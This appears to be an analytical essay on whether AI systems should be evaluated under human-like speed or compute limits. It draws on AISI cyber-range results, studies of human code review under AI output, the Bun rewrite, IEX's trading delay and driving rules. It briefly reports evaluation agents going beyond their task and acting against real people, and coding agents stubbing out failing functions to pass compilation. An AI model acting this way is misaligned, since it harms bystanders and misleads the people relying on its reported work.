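AISI also tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the exercise's 32 steps. The results below come from *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

| Model | Token budget | Average steps completed |
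|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 10 million | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 10 million | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 100 million | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | 100 million | 22 |

Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model did so in six of ten. No model that AISI tested finished with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have seen partial progress but no completed attack. Even the 100 million token limit may have been too low, because Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached it.

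The comparison with a human expert is rough, since the earlier paper gave the expert's time as 14 hours. The exercise was also easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and setting off alerts carried no penalty. Testing a model at full strength in these conditions doesn't show what it could do against strong defenders.

A later exercise, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do without them, not what the public could get them to do. There was still no security team to respond, and a fault in the setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, according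 to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

### Where a larger budget helps

Extra computing helps more on some kinds of task than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares the amounts of computing that testers typically use with much larger amounts. The table shows the average gain for six models.

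| Test | Typical budget, in tokens | Larger budget, in tokens | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
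| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the two programming tests were small partly because their typical budgets were already large. HealthBench is a clearer case of extra computing not helping, because a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. AISI suggests that models benefit most when they can check their own work, such as by running code. The FrontierMath result is less certain than it looks because it comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

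McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and on most tests they counted the attempt as a success if any answer was correct. In half the attempts, the model learned whether each answer was right. These rules make sense for finding out what a model can achieve, particularly if an attacker could also see whether something had worked, but they are less suitable for predicting ordinary use. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most of the tests.

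Full-strength testing can be dangerous. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests, and by 1 October it was able to resume most of its evaluations, with real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These precautions restrict what the agents can reach, so evaluators can still give them a large budget.

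### What a limited test can add

AISI keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens when it tracks how cyber time horizons change from year to year, although it accepts that this understates what models can do. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them. The handicap makes the test hard enough to tell models apart, much as removing a chess engine's knight at the start of a game can show how far ahead of its opponent it is.

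However, the choice of cap can change the apparent rate of progress. Newer models make better use of large budgets, and AISI found that the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A fixed budget makes the comparison consistent but can still hide how fast the most dangerous capabilities are improving.

A limited test can also help to show whether a danger comes from skill or from speed and scale. Take two hypothetical models. One succeeds at a harmful task in 95% of attempts. The other succeeds in only 1%, but someone can run 300 copies. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

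1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The two models would appear equally dangerous in a test with unlimited attempts, but not in a test with one attempt at human pace. The difference matters for policy because limiting the number of copies a customer can run would make the second model much safer but would hardly affect the first. Cost alone wouldn't necessarily stop an attacker from using the second model. At the average of about $10 per run that AISI reported for its 50-million-token tests, 300 attempts would cost about $3,000.

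Some evidence suggests that recent models are dangerous because of their skill. Even with the 2.5-million-token cap, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest cyber tasks on every attempt, and AISI estimates that each would take a human expert at least eight hours. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra's median run in Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The slower model also succeeded in every completed run, so the extra speed wasn't necessary. Speed might have been necessary if a security team had been responding, since the team would have had more time to notice an attack that lasted nearly two days.

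Neither comparison used a human pace. Nobody knows how many tokens correspond to an hour of expert work, so a token cap can show whether a model needs a large budget, but not whether it needs to work faster than a person. McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing across a wide range of budgets. High budgets show what well-funded attackers could achieve, and low budgets show what people with few resources could. A limited test is useful alongside a full-strength one, but evaluators shouldn't treat a model's failure in the limited test as evidence that it is safe.

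### Whether people can keep up

The argument for slowing down systems in use is that people can only supervise what they can follow. If an agent makes changes faster than anyone can read them, a person may still be formally in charge but will approve most of the changes without understanding them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this at a software company, using records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main version.

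Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. These figures cover the 564 developers who were active for at least three months. The company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had to handle about twice as many.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
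| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

If the baselines for volume and review are comparable, the number of pull requests reviewed by a person rose about 2.4-fold, while the number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month while approving roughly twice as many without comment.

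This supports the worry that human supervision gets thinner as output grows, but there is less evidence that it caused harm. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, which is a little generous, since the share of pull requests that weren't merged rose from 9% to 15%. However, after controlling for developer, month and size of change, they found that AI-written pull requests were as likely to be merged as others.

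These measures would miss many problems. Someone has to notice a fault before reverting the change that caused it, and fewer people were looking. Some faults appear only months later, and code can work while becoming harder to maintain. He and his colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality. The AI reviewers may also have caught faults that people missed, so less human review needn't mean worse review.

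The company was also unusual in having a public target and no limit on spending on AI tools. Developers chose when to start using the tools, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase AI caused. In their preferred estimate, which allows for company-wide changes, He and colleagues attribute an increase of 1.46 times to AI use.

Evidence from other projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traceable AI use. Weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, so it may have reflected who was using AI rather than AI itself. The review rate for "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, fell below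 30%. In repositories that stayed active throughout, their rate fell less, from about 50% before these tools were in use to 40%.

In open-source software, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI closed without an explicit review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) summarised each project separately so that the largest wouldn't dominate, and found that the typical project merged almost nothing without review, whether a person or an agent had written it. Projects that did skip reviews seemed to do so according to risk, merging 69% of agents' changes to tests without review but only 25% of their bug fixes. The loss of supervision therefore isn't inevitable, and it seems to be worst where a few people produce a lot of code.

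### Slowing each copy and limiting the total

The obvious remedy is to hold each agent to the pace of a human worker. But the amount of work that people have to supervise is

total output = number of copies × output per copy

and a human-like limit restricts only the last term. Suppose a company's reviewers can properly check 200 changes a week, and an agent at human pace makes 10. Twenty agents would keep the reviewers fully occupied. If the company ran 1,000 agents, they would produce 10,000 changes a week without any of them breaking the speed limit.

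Copies of an AI system can already do a great deal together. In a demonstration Anthropic published in April 2026, nine agents worked in parallel on an AI safety research problem for a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured, whereas two human researchers closed 23% in a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The agents averaged 89 hours each, while two people working a 40-hour week would have worked 80 hours in total. If Anthropic had slowed each agent tenfold, it could have tried to compensate by running 90 of them.

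Running many copies in parallel wouldn't always make up for a speed limit, because some tasks have to be done in order. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget between parallel attempts helped most when models were answering separate questions, and least when they had to keep working in the same environment. A speed limit on each copy would therefore slow down a long project with many dependent steps more than a search for one good idea among thousands.

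Slowing a system also doesn't change its goals. An agent with a harmful goal can still pursue it at human speed, as human criminals do. The delay gives people more time to intervene, but this helps only if someone is watching and can recognise the problem. It is most useful when harm builds up gradually, and much less useful when a single action, such as deleting the only copy of a database, does all the damage.

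Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, proposed a more drastic version of the idea. They wanted to limit the memory, processing and computing power of an artificial general intelligence so that it would be no more capable than an average person. They considered more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe, for example, because the system could then carry a copy of Wikipedia. They admitted that hardware limits would not be enough, since the system might buy computing power online or think much better than a person without thinking faster. They therefore added software restrictions, including deliberate human biases such as poor planning and a ban on rewriting its own code. They also acknowledged that such a heavily limited system might not be generally intelligent, and that nobody could use the design to build a safe superintelligence. The paper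 contains no experiments, so it does not show that the limits would work.

Slowing AI down to human pace would also delay useful work. Anthropic reported that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in the company's software interface by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, according to The Decoder. This is the company's own account, and the fixes may not have involved security. But if an agent found 800 security weaknesses and had to repair them at that human pace, attackers would have up to four years to exploit those not yet fixed. AISI notes that the same cyber skills can greatly improve defence, and a speed limit that only defenders obeyed would help attackers.

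A company could instead limit how quickly changes take effect. Agents could write and test code at full speed, but a person would have to review their changes before they went live. This would limit the total number of changes regardless of how many agents the company ran. But changes would queue up, and reviewers would feel pressure to approve them without reading them, as reviewers increasingly did in He and colleagues' study. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes can go live without human review. These might include urgent security repairs, which a person would check afterwards.

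## Whether systems in use carry such limits

A company choosing a coding agent wants to know how well the agent will do the company's work. If the agent will run all night on a hundred files at once, a test that holds it to a programmer's pace measures its performance under conditions the company won't use. Psychologists would say that such a test may lack predictive validity, meaning that its scores don't predict performance on the actual work.

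A capped test can even rank systems in the wrong order. Suppose agent X solves 60% of a company's tasks and fails the other 40% every time it tries. Agent Y has a 40% chance of solving any task, and its attempts are independent. If each agent gets one attempt, as a person would in an exam, X wins by 60% to 40%. But if the company can check answers automatically and allows five attempts, Y solves

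1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%

of the tasks, while X still solves 60%. The company should buy Y, although the exam favoured X.

Customers also pay for the very advantages that a handicap removes. Nobody buys a search engine that forgets most of what it has read.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a popular tool for running and building JavaScript programs. Anthropic bought it in December 2025, and in May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the job covered 535,496 lines of code, took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner ran about 50 automated workflows, mostly loops in which one agent wrote code, two others looked for bugs and another made corrections. Up to 64 agents worked at once.

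Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, during which they could not have fixed bugs or added features. He would never have accepted that, so the realistic alternative was to leave the job undone. He would have learned very little from a test at human pace about whether to try.

The number of agents probably explains more of this than each agent's speed does. Three engineers working for a year is about 1,100 engineer-days, counting weekends, and 64 agents working for 11 days is about 700 agent-days. If Sumner's estimate is right, an agent did only about 1.6 times as much in a day as an engineer would have, although the true figure is probably higher because 64 was the peak number of agents. Even if a cap had held each agent to an engineer's daily output, 64 of them could have finished in about 17 days, provided they could divide the work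 perfectly.

About two minutes after Sumner set the agents to work on all 1,448 files, they began interfering with each other. One set aside unfinished changes, another brought them back, and then a command discarded uncommitted work. Sumner had to ban the commands responsible. A test of a single agent would have missed this problem, however fast the agent could work, so removing the handicap isn't enough to make a test realistic.

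Other problems would have shown up in a smaller test. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, the agents replaced some functions that had errors with empty ones, which is specification gaming. He told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds.

The conditions were also unusually favourable. The agents were translating code that already worked, and they could test the result against a suite of over a million checks that didn't depend on the programming language. Few projects have anything like that. Sumner works for the company that sells the model, and the estimate of human time is his own. He lists 19 known faults that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which is independent evidence that the new version is in use but doesn't show how good the code is.

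### Why nobody wants to slow down alone

Competition strengthens the objection. For example, two trading firms might share $10 million of profit a year. A faster computer system costs $3 million, and if one firm is faster, it takes $9 million of the profit. The table shows what one firm earns, in millions of dollars, after paying for any system it buys.

| | Rival stays slow | Rival buys speed |
|---|---|---|
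| Firm stays slow | 5 | 1 |
| Firm buys speed | 6 | 2 |

Each firm earns $1 million more by buying speed, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore buy it and earn $2 million each, although they would have earned $5 million each if both had stayed slow. If only one firm handicaps itself, it earns just $1 million. A rule that limited both would leave both better off, so they might welcome it even though neither would adopt the limit alone.

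Real trading firms describe something similar. *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Rosenbaum, 2026), a US appeals court judgment, cites one firm that spent at least $10 million a year just to reduce its losses to faster traders. Another firm, Volant Trading, said the cost of keeping up had driven it out of the business.

Some limits have lasted, although this argument implies that they should disappear from any competitive market unless someone enforces them. Few of the limits that have lasted copy a human one.

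| Limit | Who sets it | Main reason | Modelled on people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay on a stock exchange | The exchange, with a regulator's approval | To protect outdated prices from faster traders | No |
| Safety standard for self-driving vehicles | Governments | To prevent crashes | Yes, but as a minimum |
| Weakened opponent in a game | The developer, often with a setting for the player | Enjoyment | Often |
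| Rate limit on an AI service | The company selling the service | To share out computing power and control costs | No |
| Working through a screen | Usually nobody; the software was built that way | No direct connection is available | By accident |

### A delay of 350 microseconds

The Investors Exchange (IEX) sends every incoming order through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre, which delays it by 350 microseconds. Human reactions take about 700 times as long, so the delay isn't meant to slow computers to human speed. It is slightly longer than the 185 to 341 microseconds that information takes to travel between the exchanges' data centres in New Jersey, which is presumably why IEX chose that length.

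The delay protects market makers, firms that continuously offer to buy and sell. When a price changes on one exchange, a market maker's offers elsewhere are briefly out of date, and a faster trader can accept them before the market maker reacts. Suppose news of a change and a fast trader's order would both reach IEX after 200 microseconds without the delay. The coil holds up the order for another 350 microseconds but not the news, so IEX's software can use that time to cancel or change the outdated offer.

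Market makers' own updates also have to go through the coil, so the delay alone wouldn't give them much of an advantage. The software gives them that advantage, so Citadel Securities, which handles about 30% of US trading in options on shares, went to court when IEX planned to extend the system to options. Citadel's lawyer said the rule "discriminated in favor of one sophisticated set of market participants", according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026).

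Citadel lost the case in May 2026, but Notice & Comment's *Eleventh Circuit Review—Reviewed* observes that the court deferred to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, both on whether a problem existed and on whether the remedy would work. The court therefore found that the SEC acted reasonably, which is a lower standard than showing that the delay improves the market.

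An earlier case about IEX's share trading provides better evidence that these tiny intervals matter. In that case, 24% of the trading took place during the 0.007% of the day when IEX's software detected that prices were about to change, which is less than two seconds of a normal trading day. A test that ignored delays this short could be badly wrong about how much money a trading program would make.

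No regulator forces traders to accept the delay, and those who dislike it can trade elsewhere. IEX has used the delay for shares since 2016, though it has only about 3% of the national market. Its options exchange would be the nineteenth in the United States, according to Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Loses Court Fight Over New IEX Options Venue* (2026). OPRA (2026), which distributes options prices, announced that the exchange planned to begin trading on 2 October 2026. So a limit can last without binding the whole market if it applies to everyone on one venue and enough customers prefer that venue.

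The same rulebook contains a threshold much closer to human pace. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Investors Exchange LLC; Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2025) describes a category of customers whose orders can go ahead of others at the same price. Someone who places more than 390 options orders a day for their own accounts, averaged over a month, doesn't qualify. A normal US trading day lasts 390 minutes, so the threshold is equivalent to one order a minute. Traders who exceed it can keep trading at that pace, but they lose this priority.

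### Self-driving vehicles and the human minimum

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The regulations require a system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver (WAM, *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States support them.

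This benchmark treats human performance as a minimum, whereas a handicap would make it a maximum. At 50 km/h, a system that brakes 0.2 seconds sooner than a person stops almost three metres earlier. Limiting it to human reaction times would lose that distance and benefit nobody, since a car and a pedestrian are not competing.

A regulator that sets a human minimum still has to choose which human to use as the standard. The choice can make the standard too easy, and Autohaus' *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos*, in the German trade press, describes the demands on driving skill as modest. If the regulator overestimates how well people drive, the minimum becomes stricter, whereas a handicap would become too loose. Manufacturers then have to build safer cars, although some useful ones may arrive later.

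Manufacturers must support their claims with simulations, track tests and trials on real roads. Simulations can cover rare dangers that would be unsafe to stage on a road, and road trials can reveal conditions the simulations left out. Neither would be much use if the vehicle drove with artificial limits during testing but not afterwards.

### Opponents that people enjoy playing

The clearest examples of handicaps that customers want are in computer games. A developer can make an opponent in a shooting game wait before firing, or miss, because few players would enjoy being hit the instant they came round a corner. Most people who buy a racing game would soon tire of losing every race to GT Sophy at full strength.

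The limits on game-playing AI often resemble human ones, since an opponent that hesitates and makes plausible mistakes is usually more fun than one that plays perfectly and then makes an absurd move. But the right level is the player's own. A beginner at chess needs a much weaker opponent than a club player does, and someone analysing a finished game will turn the limits off.

Here the deployment objection supports the handicap, because the weakened opponent is the product. A developer who tested only the full-strength version would learn very little about whether customers will enjoy the weakened one.

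### Limits on accounts

Companies that sell access to AI models commonly restrict how many requests or tokens a customer can use in a minute. These rate limits protect a shared service from overload, and customers can often get higher limits by paying more. The limits usually apply to the customer's account, so a customer can't get around them by running more copies of an agent, as they could with a speed limit on each copy.

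Rate limits can change what an agent achieves. Sumner's project produced 690 million output tokens in 11 days, an average of about 44,000 a minute. Under a hypothetical limit of 10,000 a minute, the same output would have taken at least 48 days. A company with such a limit should apply it when testing an agent, even though the limit is unrelated to how fast a person can write.

### Using software through a screen

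Some agents work with software by looking at the screen and operating a mouse and keyboard, even when a direct data connection would be faster. If an agent has to update 200 customer records this way, and each record takes ten actions of three seconds, the job takes 100 minutes. A direct connection might let the agent send all the changes in one request.

Agents use the screen because most software is made for people, and much of it has no direct connection or offers only some of its functions through one. Some customers may also like to watch what an agent is doing. Otherwise there is little reason to keep this limit once a better connection exists. Sumner's agents, for example, worked with files and lists of compiler errors, and would have gained nothing from clicking through menus.

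A test should use the screen if the agent will use it in practice, because a direct connection would hide failures such as clicking the wrong button or missing a warning. If the agent will have a direct connection in practice, testing it through the screen would make it look slower than it is.

### How well the pattern holds

These cases suggest that a limit on speed or access is most likely to last when someone imposes it on all competitors or when customers want it. IEX partly meets both conditions, since everyone on the exchange faces the same delay and traders choose to go there. Game players ask for weaker opponents, and a company that slows its agents so staff can check their work is also a customer that wants the limit. Rate limits fit this pattern less well because customers would rather not have them, but the seller can enforce them and customers get a more reliable service in return.

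Screen-based agents are an exception. They remain slow because replacing old software costs money, so a limit can last for years even when no rule requires it and customers are unhappy with it. The driving standard places no limit on ability, and shows only that a regulator can use a human benchmark without imposing a human maximum.

The evidence for the pattern is also selective. All these limits survived long enough for people to notice them, while a company that handicapped its product and lost its customers may have left no trace. Volant is a useful counterexample, but it was slow because speed was expensive, not on principle. A proper test would follow many limits from their introduction and count how many lasted.

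### Matching the test to the use

As a practical rule, a system should be tested under the conditions in which people expect to use it. For a coding agent, those conditions include the same tools, number of copies, rate limit and budget, with the same people reviewing its work. For a trading program, they include the delays on each exchange. The test should include a human-like limit if that limit will apply in use. Otherwise, a test with the limit may still help explain where the system's strength comes from, but it shouldn't be the main evidence for what the system will do.

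This rule's weakness is that conditions change after the test. If the company limited to 10,000 tokens a minute had its limit raised to 50,000, the minimum time for Sumner's job would fall from 48 days to less than ten. An evaluator who had dismissed the rewrite as too slow would then be wrong, even though the model hadn't changed. Conditions can also get worse. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that when Gergely met Sumner, the model behind the rewrite was unavailable because of US export controls.

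Testers can reduce this problem by trying some conditions more generous than they expect and recording which conditions the result depends on. Similarly, IEX has to state in its options exchange's rules the settings that determine when the software cancels an offer, and it must file a proposed rule change with the SEC before altering them. An AI company, by contrast, can usually raise a rate limit or add a tool without asking whoever tested the model.

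Regulators of self-driving vehicles don't rely on predicting every change. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a proposal that requires manufacturers to monitor and report on vehicles after they go on sale, and WAM reports that the vehicles must also record safety data. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology. Monitoring can reveal that a car tested on dry roads performs badly in snow only after someone has driven it in snow.
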